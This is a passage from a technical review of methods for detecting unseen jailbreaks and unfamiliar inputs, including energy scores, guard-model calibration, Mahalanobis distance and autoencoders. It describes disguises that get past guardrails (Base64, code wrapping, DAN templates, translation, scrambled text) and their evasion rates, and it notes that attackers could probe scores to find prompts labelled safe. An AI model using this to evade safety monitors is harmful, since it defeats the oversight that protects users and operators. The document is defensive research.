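Most research on these scores uses classifiers with ten or more classes, while a safety classifier often has only two. With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the logits.

| Logits for "safe" and "unsafe" | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.993 | −log(e⁶ + e¹) = −6.007 |
| 11 and 6 | 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.993 | −log(e¹¹ + e⁶) = −11.007 |

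Energy can therefore separate two inputs that have the same confidence, if their logits rise and fall together in some informative way. Whether they do depends on how the developer built the classifier. If the developer trains a new two-class layer, each training step changes the weights behind the two logits by equal and opposite amounts, so the sum of those weights stays at its random starting value, which is usually small. Every input with a confidence of 0.993 would then have logits close to 2.5 and −2.5, and an energy close to −2.51. In a guard model that answers in words, the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" come from a layer that existed before the safety training. These logits have more room to vary together, but that variation may be unrelated to how unfamiliar the input is.

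Many classifiers, including the simplest activation probes, have just one output s. The sigmoid function converts it into a harm score p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This is the same as a two-class softmax with the logits s and 0, so the energy is

E = −log(eˢ + 1) = log(1 − p)

The table applies this to four of the cookery assistant's inputs, with the harm scores they had earlier.

| Input | Harm score | Energy | Confidence |
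|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe, plain request | 0.97 | −3.51 | 0.97 |
| Biscuit recipe, inside an email (new technique) | 0.30 | −0.36 | 0.70 |
| "How do I boil an egg?" | 0.17 | −0.19 | 0.83 |
| "Will it rain tomorrow?" | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 |

The energy is only the harm score on another scale, so it adds no information. It's also a poor rejection score here. The inputs with the lowest harm scores have the highest energy, so a threshold that rejects the biscuit email would also reject the questions about eggs and rain. Confidence does better in this example, since the email's score is the closest to 0.5. But confidence is also calculated from the harm score alone, so if the email had scored 0.05, no rule based on that score could have separated it from the question about rain.

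### Setting a threshold

A developer can set a rejection threshold using only familiar data, without knowing what unfamiliar inputs look like. One method is to compute the energy of 10,000 familiar inputs that were not used in training and put the threshold where 95% of them fall below it. The system will then reject about 5% of similar inputs. Because this method uses no unfamiliar inputs, the developer can't tell how many of them the system will fail to reject.

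Researchers measure those misses by running the detector on a test set of unfamiliar inputs. Image papers report the miss rate as the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, on which random guessing would score 95%.

A 5% rejection rate on familiar inputs would be far too high for most live systems. To reject only 0.1%, an operator has to set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile, which leaves only ten of the 10,000 examples above it. More unfamiliar inputs will then get through, so the miss rates reported in image papers are lower than they would be in such a system.

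### Training with example outliers

Ordinary training doesn't control the energy, so Liu and colleagues also proposed a loss that does. It requires a set of example outliers, which don't need class labels. The network trains on its usual loss plus λ times an energy term, where λ is 0.1 in their experiments. The energy term is the average over familiar inputs of

max(0, E(x) − m_in)²

plus the average over outliers of

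max(0, m_out − E(x))²

The first part penalises familiar inputs whose energy is above the margin m_in, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below m_out. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were −23 for m_in and −5 for m_out. A familiar picture with an energy of −20 is 3 above its margin and adds a penalty of 9, while one at −25 adds nothing. An outlier at −11 is 6 below its margin and adds 36.

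This training cut the average miss rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.0% to 3.3% when it used a large collection of web images as outliers. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, it cut the rate from 73.6% to 47.6%. The outliers and the test images came from different datasets, but a collection that broad probably includes images similar to some test images.

The right margins depend on the network. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, a 2026 evaluation on plant diseases, sets them from the energies of its own validation images instead of copying the original values. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raise a more basic problem. An input's energy equals its negative log density only up to a constant, log Z. The constant is the same for every input, so it doesn't matter once the network is trained. But it changes during training, so lowering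 an input's energy doesn't necessarily raise its density. Their replacement loss uses only the difference between two energies, so the constant cancels.

The example outliers in this experiment were training images that had been rotated, blurred or otherwise altered. On CIFAR-100, the new loss raised the average AUROC from 0.833 with the old loss to 0.880. But when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, which closely resembles CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.752, lower than the 0.791 the energy score reached without any special training. Training on example outliers can improve a detector's average performance and still make it worse on inputs that closely resemble familiar ones.

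Energy-margin training makes more sense for strange text that nobody has labelled as safe or unsafe than for attacks. Attacks are the most obvious outliers for a safety classifier, but a developer who has examples of an attack would normally label them "unsafe" and train on them directly, and that attack would then no longer be unseen.

### Results on images and text

Liu and colleagues' original results made energy look clearly better than confidence. Later tests on OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks, are less favourable.

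| Test | Familiar images | Confidence: AUROC, miss rate | Energy: AUROC, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 0.909, 51.0% | 0.919, 33.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-100 | 0.755, 80.4% | 0.796, 73.6% |
| Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 0.898, 37.2% | 0.900, 48.2% |
| Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-100 | 0.786, 57.4% | 0.802, 56.3% |

The two pairs of tests used different networks and different unfamiliar images, so their rates aren't directly comparable. In the 2024 tests, energy had almost no advantage over confidence, and on CIFAR-10 its miss rate was 11 percentage points higher. Even in the 2020 tests, energy had a lower AUROC than confidence on two of the six sets of unfamiliar images used with CIFAR-10.

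Both scores also often miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. When the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, confidence missed 53% of them and energy missed 67%. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that scores computed from a trained classifier often stop improving on large benchmarks of this kind. Detecting attacks that look like ordinary requests is closer to this problem than to picking out house numbers among photographs of animals.

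Confidence and energy scores still serve as baselines for new methods, as in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). According to *VOLTA* (2026), earlier work found that many methods that beat confidence at detecting unfamiliar inputs are worse than confidence at identifying the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. An operator would usually want to find both unfamiliar inputs and mistakes.

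The most encouraging results on text come from intent detection, where a classifier identifies what a user wants an assistant to do. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) uses CLINC, a dataset of short requests with 150 known intents. The test set has 4,500 requests with known intents and 1,000 with unknown ones. The last column is calculated from the paper's F1 and recall.

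| Score | F1 on unknown intents | Unknown intents caught | Known intents wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 44.9 | 41% | about 10% |
| Energy | 69.6 | 68% | about 6% |
| Energy with margin training | 74.1 | 74% | about 6% |

Energy scores detected far more of the unknown intents and rejected fewer of the known ones. Margin training, which used a small set of labelled outliers, improved the results a little further. Energy scores also did slightly better than a method based on Mahalanobis distance, which had an F1 of 65.8.

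These results may not carry over to safety classifiers. CLINC has 150 narrow classes, so a new kind of request is likely to fit none of them, and all the logits can be low. A safety classifier's "safe" class has to cover every kind of harmless request, so a new attack can get a high logit there. The people who wrote the CLINC requests also weren't trying to disguise them.

### How reliable a guard model's confidence is

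Some operators may want to treat confidence as a probability, for instance by sending every decision below 90% confidence to a human reviewer. This requires the model to be well calibrated, meaning that decisions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, you group decisions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of decisions in its bin. Suppose a model makes 800 decisions at 95% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 200 at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%.

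Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 datasets. They computed confidence by applying softmax to the logits for the two possible verdicts, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Three of the four models whose confidence they plotted were more than 90% confident in most of their decisions. On prompts, the average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. A single word could also change the scores a lot. Llama Guard gave a blank space a 75.5% probability of being safe and gave the word "unsafe" 18.2%.

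On a set of jailbreaks, the classifiers were generally worse calibrated when judging prompts than when judging the models' responses. The paper suggests that this is because jailbreaks change prompts more than they change responses. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 on the jailbreak prompts but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%.

If both figures come from the same decisions, most of that calibration error comes from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8 means that WildGuard got at most 13.4% of the prompts wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. At least 21 of the 35 points would therefore come from decisions that were right more often than their confidence implied, and WildGuard would have been underconfident about many jailbreaks that it caught. A rejection rule relies on lower confidence on unfamiliar attacks, but that is of little use for attacks that the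 classifier has already flagged.

Liu, Huang and colleagues tried several ways to improve calibration without retraining. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant chosen on separate data, which makes an overconfident model less confident. It lowered WildGuard's average ECE on prompts only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Another method corrects for the verdict a model gives to an empty input. It improved calibration on prompts for most models but raised WildGuard's ECE to 24.1%.

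Rejecting inputs by confidence depends on missed attacks having lower confidence than harmless inputs, and better calibration would not necessarily improve this. With two classes, temperature scaling changes every confidence value but keeps the inputs in the same order. If the developer sets the threshold to reject the 5% of familiar inputs with the lowest confidence, the system rejects the same inputs before and after scaling.

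More recent guard models are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested 13 of them on seven datasets excluded from the training data of the paper's own model. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 8.8% to 25.8%, and the paper's own model had the lowest ECE. Llama Guard 4 had an ECE of 12.7%, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, and also did much worse than Llama Guard 3 on a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

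*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured how confident ProtectAI's prompt injection detector and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 were when they missed attacks. For each detector, Biswas set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on ordinary harmless prompts, then kept it fixed while testing on jailbreaks and on injections in emails and tables. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the type of attack. But in every case with enough misses to measure, the detector gave the missed attacks an average probability of being harmless between 0.99 and 1.00. A rule that sends uncertain cases to a stronger model would have let almost all of them through.

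Part of this may result from how the threshold is set. For example, if the threshold is 0.01 because 99% of harmless prompts score below that, any missed attack must also score below 0.01. But the practical problem remains, because the operator can't lower the threshold without flagging more harmless prompts.

An overall calibration score can hide these misses. On a set of 60 harmful injections and 778 harmless documents, a Prompt Guard 2 model had an overall ECE of only 6.2%, but its error on the attacks alone was 90.7%. Because attacks made up about 7% of the set, a detector that gave every input a harm score of zero would have an overall ECE of only about 7%, despite missing every attack.

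### Estimating risk from the start of an answer

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guardrail to output a probability instead of a verdict. When the main model has written only the first few tokens of an answer, the guardrail estimates the chance that the full answer will be unsafe. A probability suits this stage because the same opening can lead to either a safe or an unsafe answer.

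To create the training targets, Huang and colleagues stopped a language model after 5 to 15 tokens and had it finish the answer 16 times. A second model judged each complete answer, and the target was the fraction it marked unsafe (0.25 for 4 of 16). ProbGuard receives the prompt and, for each token so far, the 50 most likely candidates with their probabilities, but not the finished answers. It represents each step as an average of the candidates' embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens), weighted by probability. This retains information about what the main model might have written instead, and the method works across models with different vocabularies.

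After ten tokens, ProbGuard had the lowest ECE of 14 methods in eight of the nine combinations of three language models and three datasets. With Qwen3-8B on one dataset, its ECE was 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the next best method. But this comparison favours ProbGuard, because Huang and colleagues scored every method against the share of continuations that their own judge marked as unsafe, which is what they had trained ProbGuard to predict. The test prompts, though new, also came from the same three sources as the training prompts.

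For the jailbreak tests, Huang and colleagues ran six attack methods on requests from two other sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, with Qwen3-8B as the main model. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 54% of the time on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With ProbGuard stopping answers after ten tokens, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time on either benchmark. Llama Guard 3, which had the best average among the other defences, let through 3.7% of attacks on AdvBench and 1.2% on HarmBench.

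These are good results for generalisation, though two of the training sources also contain jailbreaks, so some of the techniques may have been familiar. The results don't include calibration on jailbreaks, and success rates don't show how often ProbGuard stops harmless answers. ProbGuard also doesn't detect unfamiliarity. If a strange prompt produces an ordinary refusal, it should output a low risk. Because ProbGuard looks at the answer, which may be of a familiar kind even if the prompt isn't, it avoids some of the difficulty of new disguises.

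### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a better formula can't fix the weakness of such scores. Confidence and energy measure whether a classifier is uncertain about which of its labels to assign. Distance methods measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. The operator wants to know whether the input comes from a different source than the training data, but training only on familiar classes doesn't require a classifier to learn that.

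Li and colleagues showed that unfamiliar inputs can get confident labels. They trained a small network only on pictures of automobiles and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. The network had learned only the features that separate trucks from automobiles, and on those features the dogs fell well inside the truck side. The same problem leads Scheirer and colleagues' machine to label a raccoon as a dog.

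Larger networks also made this mistake. Li and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using close-up pictures of striped patterns as the unfamiliar inputs. The networks were about as confident on the stripes as on familiar photographs, so detection accuracy was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, confidence scores missed an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images, and energy scores missed more than 60%.

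A network can also be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network may reasonably divide its probability between two labels. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was about 0.6. In the cookery example, the question about who invented the croissant is a familiar kind of harmless question, but it mentions baking. A rule based on uncertainty might reject it while accepting the biscuit email.

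Distance methods failed in a similar way. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 0.54. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much any distance method could achieve. Even with this extra information, it couldn't fully separate the harder sets. In other cases the useful features were present but mixed with irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best selection for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose the right features for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

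The paper's test on text is less convincing. The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Confidence and energy scores missed at least 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions, which is no better than guessing. But the caption dataset has the same three labels, so a good model should classify these pairs confidently instead of rejecting them. The scores missed 83–88% of examples from a dataset adapted from question answering, which is a better example of an unfamiliar task.

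Li and colleagues then examined six proposed fixes.

| Fix | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine confidence with feature distance | Helped some networks on one set of images, with no clear advantage on two others |
| Train the network to be uncertain about example outliers | Improved detection on most sets, but made the network less accurate on familiar classes in a new style |
| Measure uncertainty about the network's own weights | This uncertainty shrank as training data grew, and detection got worse |
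| Add a class for "anything else" | Worked only when the new inputs resembled the outliers used in training |
| Use larger networks and more data | Helped, but even the largest network left more than 5% error that no method using its features could remove |
| Model the density of familiar data | A better model of familiar data was often a worse detector |

Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "anything else" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A safety classifier trained on a few strange attacks could similarly miss attacks that don't resemble them.

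Training on outliers also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of familiar classes that came from other collections or had added noise and blur. A request on a known harm topic in a new disguise is a similar change, and a safety classifier needs to generalise to it. Making the classifier uncertain about everything unusual could help it reject unfamiliar inputs but make it worse at recognising these disguised requests.

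Li and colleagues explain the density result with a simple example in which rarity in the training data is an imperfect guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from the same curve centred on 2. An exact model of the familiar data treats −1.5 and 1.5 as equally unusual, although 1.5 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Ranking inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while ranking them by value, with larger numbers counted as less familiar, gives 0.92. But choosing the better ranking requires knowing which side of 0 the unfamiliar inputs lie on.

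### Whether the scores are still useful

Despite this objection, a score that doesn't measure exactly the right thing can still be useful, as long as it is higher for most unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and that training on many classes generally improves them. In the intent detection results, for example, energy scores caught about two-thirds of unknown requests with a moderate rate of false rejections.

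Some of the failures reported elsewhere also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark in which one of the "unknown" classes had been part of the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, far below chance, to 0.911. But the paper doesn't dispute Li and colleagues' main finding, and its own tests showed the same kind of gap between ordinary detectors and those with access to the unfamiliar data.

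Uncertainty can also be used more modestly, to decide which inputs need a second check. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes an intent classifier that handles clear requests itself. When its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, it passes the request and the most likely labels to a language model, which either picks one of those labels or marks the request as out of scope. The language model makes the final decision on these requests, so the uncertainty score doesn't have to identify unfamiliar ones on its own. But as in Kramár and colleagues' cascade, a request that the classifier confidently mislabels never reaches the language model.

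In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a safety guardrail's decision was correct, given the input and the decision. They tested this with three guardrails and 13 datasets, holding out each dataset in turn. The predicted probabilities could be badly calibrated on a new dataset, but they still helped to rank the decisions by reliability. Averaged over the datasets, the guardrails were wrong 31–42% of the time. By keeping only the decisions ranked most reliable, they could lower the error rate to 15% while retaining 37.5–52.0% of the decisions.

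This supports the idea that a badly calibrated score can still be useful. It is weaker evidence about confidence and energy, because the scores came from a second model with its own knowledge of the input. The cut-offs also depended on the correct labels for the test data. An operator facing a new attack wouldn't have those labels, and couldn't use unreliable probabilities to tell where the error rate reaches 15%. About half or more of the decisions would still need another check.

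Li and colleagues' objection is therefore right about guarantees, and it agrees with the theoretical results on detectors that learn from familiar data alone, but it doesn't show that confidence and energy are useless. They're most likely to help when a classifier has many narrow classes and a new input fits none of them. A two-class safety classifier is close to the opposite case, and Biswas's results show that it can be extremely confident when it misses an attack. Its low-confidence scores are a reasonable way to select borderline inputs for a stronger model, but a poor defence against new attacks. Energy adds nothing if the classifier has only one output, and probably little if the developer trained a new two-class layer. An attacker who can observe the scores may also be able to look for prompts that the classifier confidently labels "safe".

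Energy might work better if it came from a classifier that sorts prompts into many harm topics and many ordinary types of request. To test this, a developer could hold one family of attacks out of training, find which of those attacks the classifier labels as safe, and compare their energies with those of harmless traffic. The developer could then measure how many of the missed attacks the energy threshold catches at a false alarm rate the operator can accept, which is more useful than the overall AUROC.

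## Distance and anomaly detectors tested on unseen jailbreaks

Confidence and energy scores use only a classifier's outputs. Other rejection methods use its features, the numbers inside the network from which it computes those outputs. These methods learn the usual pattern of features for ordinary prompts and flag prompts whose features are far from it or don't fit it. They can flag an attack even when the classifier confidently labels it "safe". Li and colleagues' objection still applies, since a network can give an unfamiliar input familiar features, but some of these detectors have had near-perfect results on unseen jailbreaks.

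### Mahalanobis distance and reconstruction error

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average of a group, allowing for how much the group varies in that direction. For an input with features f and a group with average μ, it is

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

Suppose a detector for the cookery assistant uses two features, the length of a prompt and the number of food words in it. The developer rescales both so that harmless prompts have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Longer prompts usually mention more food, and the correlation between the two features is 0.8. For a prompt with length a and food words b, the formula becomes

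d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

A long prompt with many food words, at (2, 2), has a distance of 2.1. A long prompt with few food words, at (2, −2), has a distance of 6.3, even though both prompts are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. If the features follow a bell curve, 99% of harmless prompts lie within a distance of about 3.0. A detector with that threshold would accept the first prompt and reject the second. The rejected prompt might be an attack hidden in an email or a harmless letter in Welsh.

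An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. The developer trains it only on harmless inputs, so it learns their patterns and tends to make larger errors on inputs that break them. The anomaly score, called the reconstruction error, is the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version. In the cookery example, a simple autoencoder could keep only the average of the two features and use it to rebuild both. It would compress (2, 2) to 2 and rebuild it exactly, but it would compress (2, −2) to 0 and rebuild it as (0, 0), with an error of 4 + 4 = 8.

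| Prompt | Features | Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, many food words | (2, 2) | 2.1 | 0 |
| Long, few food words | (2, −2) | 6.3 | 8 |
| Extremely long, extremely many food words | (6, 6) | 6.3 | 0 |

The last prompt is far from anything in the training data, but it follows the usual pattern, so the autoencoder rebuilds it perfectly. Larger autoencoders are harder to predict, but they can also rebuild some inputs unlike any they trained on.

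### AdaptiveGuard

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, developed a distance detector with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a customer assistant based on a language model. They first tested how well an existing guardrail, LlamaGuard-8B, handled disguised requests. They rewrote each of 100 unsafe prompts from the public Aegis dataset in three ways.

| Form of the request | Share caught |
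|---|---|
| Plain English | 72% |
| SmartGPT: split into pieces that the model has to join | 50% |
| Code Chameleon: placed inside program code | 20% |
| Base64: written as a string of letters and digits | 12% |

Every row uses the same 100 requests, so the harm topics stay constant and only the technique changes. This isolates the effect of technique better than most tests of released guardrails do. Yang and colleagues assume that LlamaGuard's training data did not include the three disguises.

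Their own guardrail is a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained it on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts from Aegis, all under 100 characters to match the usual length of Transurban's customer queries. They also used 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection as example outliers. An energy-margin loss pushed the energy of these jailbreaks away from that of the Aegis prompts, but the jailbreaks weren't used to teach the model the safe and unsafe labels.

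To detect unfamiliar prompts, Yang and colleagues average the features of all tokens in each prompt at the second-to-last layer. They compute one mean for the safe training prompts, one for the unsafe ones, and a covariance matrix that both groups share. A new prompt's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer mean. If the score exceeds the 99th percentile of the training prompts' scores, the system flags the prompt as unfamiliar, regardless of the classifier's label.

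The test used 1,050 new unsafe prompts from Aegis, 105 for each of ten disguises. The disguises included the three in the table, well-known role-play templates such as DAN, nested fictional scenarios, a simple letter-substitution cipher and translation into Zulu. The ordinary prompts were 314 safe and 640 unsafe requests in natural language. The detector flagged 95.5% of the disguised prompts, and 96.8% of its flags were correct.

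These figures imply that it flagged about 1,003 disguised prompts and 33 ordinary ones, a false positive rate of about 3.5%. A threshold at the 99th percentile should reject only about 1% of familiar prompts. The rate may be higher because Yang and colleagues set the threshold on the same prompts they used to train the network, and new prompts tend to lie somewhat further from the means. They also tried the 90th and 95th percentiles and chose the best of the three on the test set, which probably inflates the result slightly.

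Mahalanobis distance had a higher F1 than the energy score, a likelihood ratio and a disagreement score, all computed for the same guardrail. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of a prompt under the model with its probability under a background model. The disagreement score measures how much the predictions of several models, or several randomised runs of one model, differ. Distance did better than energy even though the training loss had directly separated the energies of familiar prompts and outliers.

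### What the distance responded to

The detector may have relied on little more than length and format. Its familiar training prompts were short and mostly in ordinary English. A template such as DAN wraps the request in a long set of instructions, and Base64, Zulu and program code don't look like ordinary English. A rule that flagged any prompt with many characters or few English words might have done nearly as well. Yang and colleagues didn't test such a rule, and they don't report whether the 954 ordinary test prompts were also under 100 characters.

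None of the ten disguises is a short, plainly worded request made to sound legitimate, such as the professional framings that got past most guardrails in Young's test. The result is therefore good evidence that distance can detect encodings and elaborate templates, but much weaker evidence that it can detect attacks that read like ordinary messages.

The test attacks may also be less novel than they appear. DAN and AIM, two of the test templates, had circulated widely before the study, so the 17,176 jailbreaks used as example outliers in training could include them or close variants. The paper reports no check for this overlap. A stricter test would remove each technique from the outliers before testing on it, as in the hold-out experiments.

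The test's most serious omission is unfamiliar but harmless prompts. Every harmless prompt was an ordinary request from the same dataset as the training data. The test included no harmless questions in Zulu, harmless code or long customer complaints, though a toll company would receive at least some of these. A distance detector might reject many of them for the same reasons it rejects attacks. The 3.5% false positive rate was therefore measured only on the easiest harmless traffic.

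### Learning from flagged prompts

AdaptiveGuard also updates its classifier on the flagged prompts using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. For each disguise, Yang and colleagues set aside 50 flagged prompts for testing and updated the guardrail on the rest, one at a time.

AdaptiveGuard needed a median of 2 updates to reach its best catch rate on the test prompts (range 2 to 38, depending on the disguise). LlamaGuard, updated the same way, needed a median of 4. Templates were easy to learn, while Base64 and Zulu took longer and often levelled off at a lower catch rate. When a single copy of AdaptiveGuard learned all ten disguises in sequence, it caught every test prompt for each one. However, each disguise was tested at the time of its own updates, so this doesn't show how well the guardrail retained what it had learned about earlier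 ones. Its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%.

Learning a template from two examples is useful if a person has confirmed that they are attacks. In this experiment, every prompt used for an update was a real attack that the detector had correctly flagged. A live system would also flag harmless prompts, which could easily outnumber the attacks. If it automatically learned to label every flagged prompt unsafe, a few harmless letters in Welsh could lead it to block other Welsh prompts. Balachandran argues that recalibrating without labels carries a related danger, because the system can't tell a change in its users' habits from an attack. Measuring F1 on ordinary English prompts wouldn't reveal either problem.

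### Learning to Detect

In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined activation probes with an autoencoder to detect jailbreaks in models that take both images and text. They trained the detector without any jailbreaks and tested it on LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM.

First, they trained a linear probe at every layer to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using only 100 of each. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, and the harmless ones from GQA, a collection of questions about pictures. An image generator made a matching picture for each request. They kept the layers where the probe was at least 90% accurate on separate validation data. The probes at those layers turn each input into a short list of probabilities, each estimating from that layer's activations how likely the input is to be harmful.

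They then trained an autoencoder on the lists from 320 harmless inputs and used its reconstruction error as the anomaly score. On average, a jailbreak's harm probabilities fall between those of a harmless input and those of an undisguised harmful request. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the attack changes the model's final output but leaves some of the original request's harmful meaning detectable in the middle layers.

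The AUROC was at least 0.9997 for each of five attacks on each of three models. Rival methods were much less consistent. GradSafe, which examines the model's gradients, had an AUROC of 1.00 on one attack against LLaVA but 0.06 on another, which is far worse than guessing. HiddenDetect, which compares activations with those associated with refusals, had AUROCs from 0.34 to nearly 1.00.

The result depends on the probes, which are trained on labelled harmful requests. When Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder raw activations instead of the probes' probabilities, the average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48. The autoencoder rebuilt the attacks better than it rebuilt new harmless inputs. This may be partly because 320 examples are very few for so many activations. Besides unfamiliarity, the full method relies on the probes generalising from plain harmful requests to disguised ones, and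 it uses the autoencoder to combine their outputs. Flagging an input whenever any one layer's probability exceeded a threshold was less accurate, with average AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.88.

### A different set of harmless inputs

The harmless inputs in the main test came from SEED-Bench, another collection of questions about pictures. When Liang and colleagues replaced them with inputs from MM-Vet2, which has more complex tasks, the average AUROC fell to between 0.968 and 0.982, depending on the model. The lowest AUROC for any single attack was 0.891.

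The reconstruction errors show a larger problem. For practical use, the paper sets an alarm threshold at the 90th percentile of errors on MOAT, a third harmless dataset.

| Model | Alarm threshold | Average error, SEED-Bench | Average error, MM-Vet2 | Lowest average error for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.075 | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.071 | 0.008 | 0.106 | 0.382 |
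| CogVLM | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.225 |

On all three models, the average error for harmless MM-Vet2 inputs is high enough for the detector to flag. The detector would clearly flag many of these inputs, though not necessarily most, because a few very high errors can raise the average.

A later revision, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, makes MM-Vet2 the main source of harmless inputs and adds a sixth attack. The average AUROC is still high, between 0.971 and 0.984. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches far fewer attacks than with SEED-Bench, where it caught 99.9–100% on average.

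| Attack | What it does | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | Constructs an image and then perturbs it | 98.0% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| VAJM | Adjusts an image's pixels to make the model comply | 79.7% | 99.5% | 93.8% |
| FC-Attack | Presents the request as a flowchart | 47.7% | 99.9% | 70.5% |
| JOOD | Transforms the input into an unusual form | 44.3% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| UMK | Adjusts the pixels and adds a generated text prefix | 22.3% | 79.0% | 89.5% |
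| MML | Hides the request in altered text that the model has to decode | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | | 48.7% | 76.4% | 71.7% |

AUROC is especially misleading for MML. On LLaVA, the detector's AUROC for MML attacks was 0.96, but it caught none of them at a 1% false positive rate. In the earlier version's data, errors for MML were all between 0.44 and 0.54, while errors for the harmless MM-Vet2 inputs were mostly low but reached 0.75. MML attacks therefore had higher errors than most harmless inputs, but a threshold high enough to pass 99% of harmless inputs also passed every MML attack. That threshold depends on only about four of the 400 harmless test inputs, so the exact catch rates are uncertain.

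In one example of this overlap from the revision, a harmless request to write Python code that reproduces a figure had a higher anomaly score than an MML attack that asked the model to unscramble mirrored text. Liang and colleagues suggest that the harmless task was unusually complex. But complexity doesn't always cause high scores. Questions on art, computer science and mathematics from MMMU, a university-level benchmark, had average scores similar to or lower than those of MM-Vet2.

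Another possible explanation is that the probes learned to separate instructions from questions. AdvBench consists largely of instructions, while the harmless training data consists of questions such as "Is the light vehicle tall and large?" Wang, Wei and colleagues found that probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset often learned this kind of shortcut. This would explain why the probes easily separated SEED-Bench questions from attacks, but not a harmless instruction to write code. Liang and colleagues replaced AdvBench with HarmBench and got similar or better results, but HarmBench also contains many instructions. Adding harmless instructions to the training data would be a better test.

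Training the autoencoder to make large errors on plain harmful requests improved detection of MML on all three models, raising the AUROC on CogVLM from 0.880 to 0.991. But it made detection of JOOD worse on all three, and the average rose on two models and fell on the third. Training with example outliers for images likewise helped with some unfamiliar inputs and hurt with others.

The revision also sets its alarm thresholds using about 100 harmless inputs from MM-Vet2 itself, and they are three to five times higher than the earlier version's thresholds, which came from MOAT. An operator would similarly need examples of its own harmless traffic to set a usable threshold, and would have to reset it when that traffic changed. Both versions set the threshold at the 90th percentile, so about one in ten harmless inputs would trigger a false alarm.

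### Distance on a new dataset

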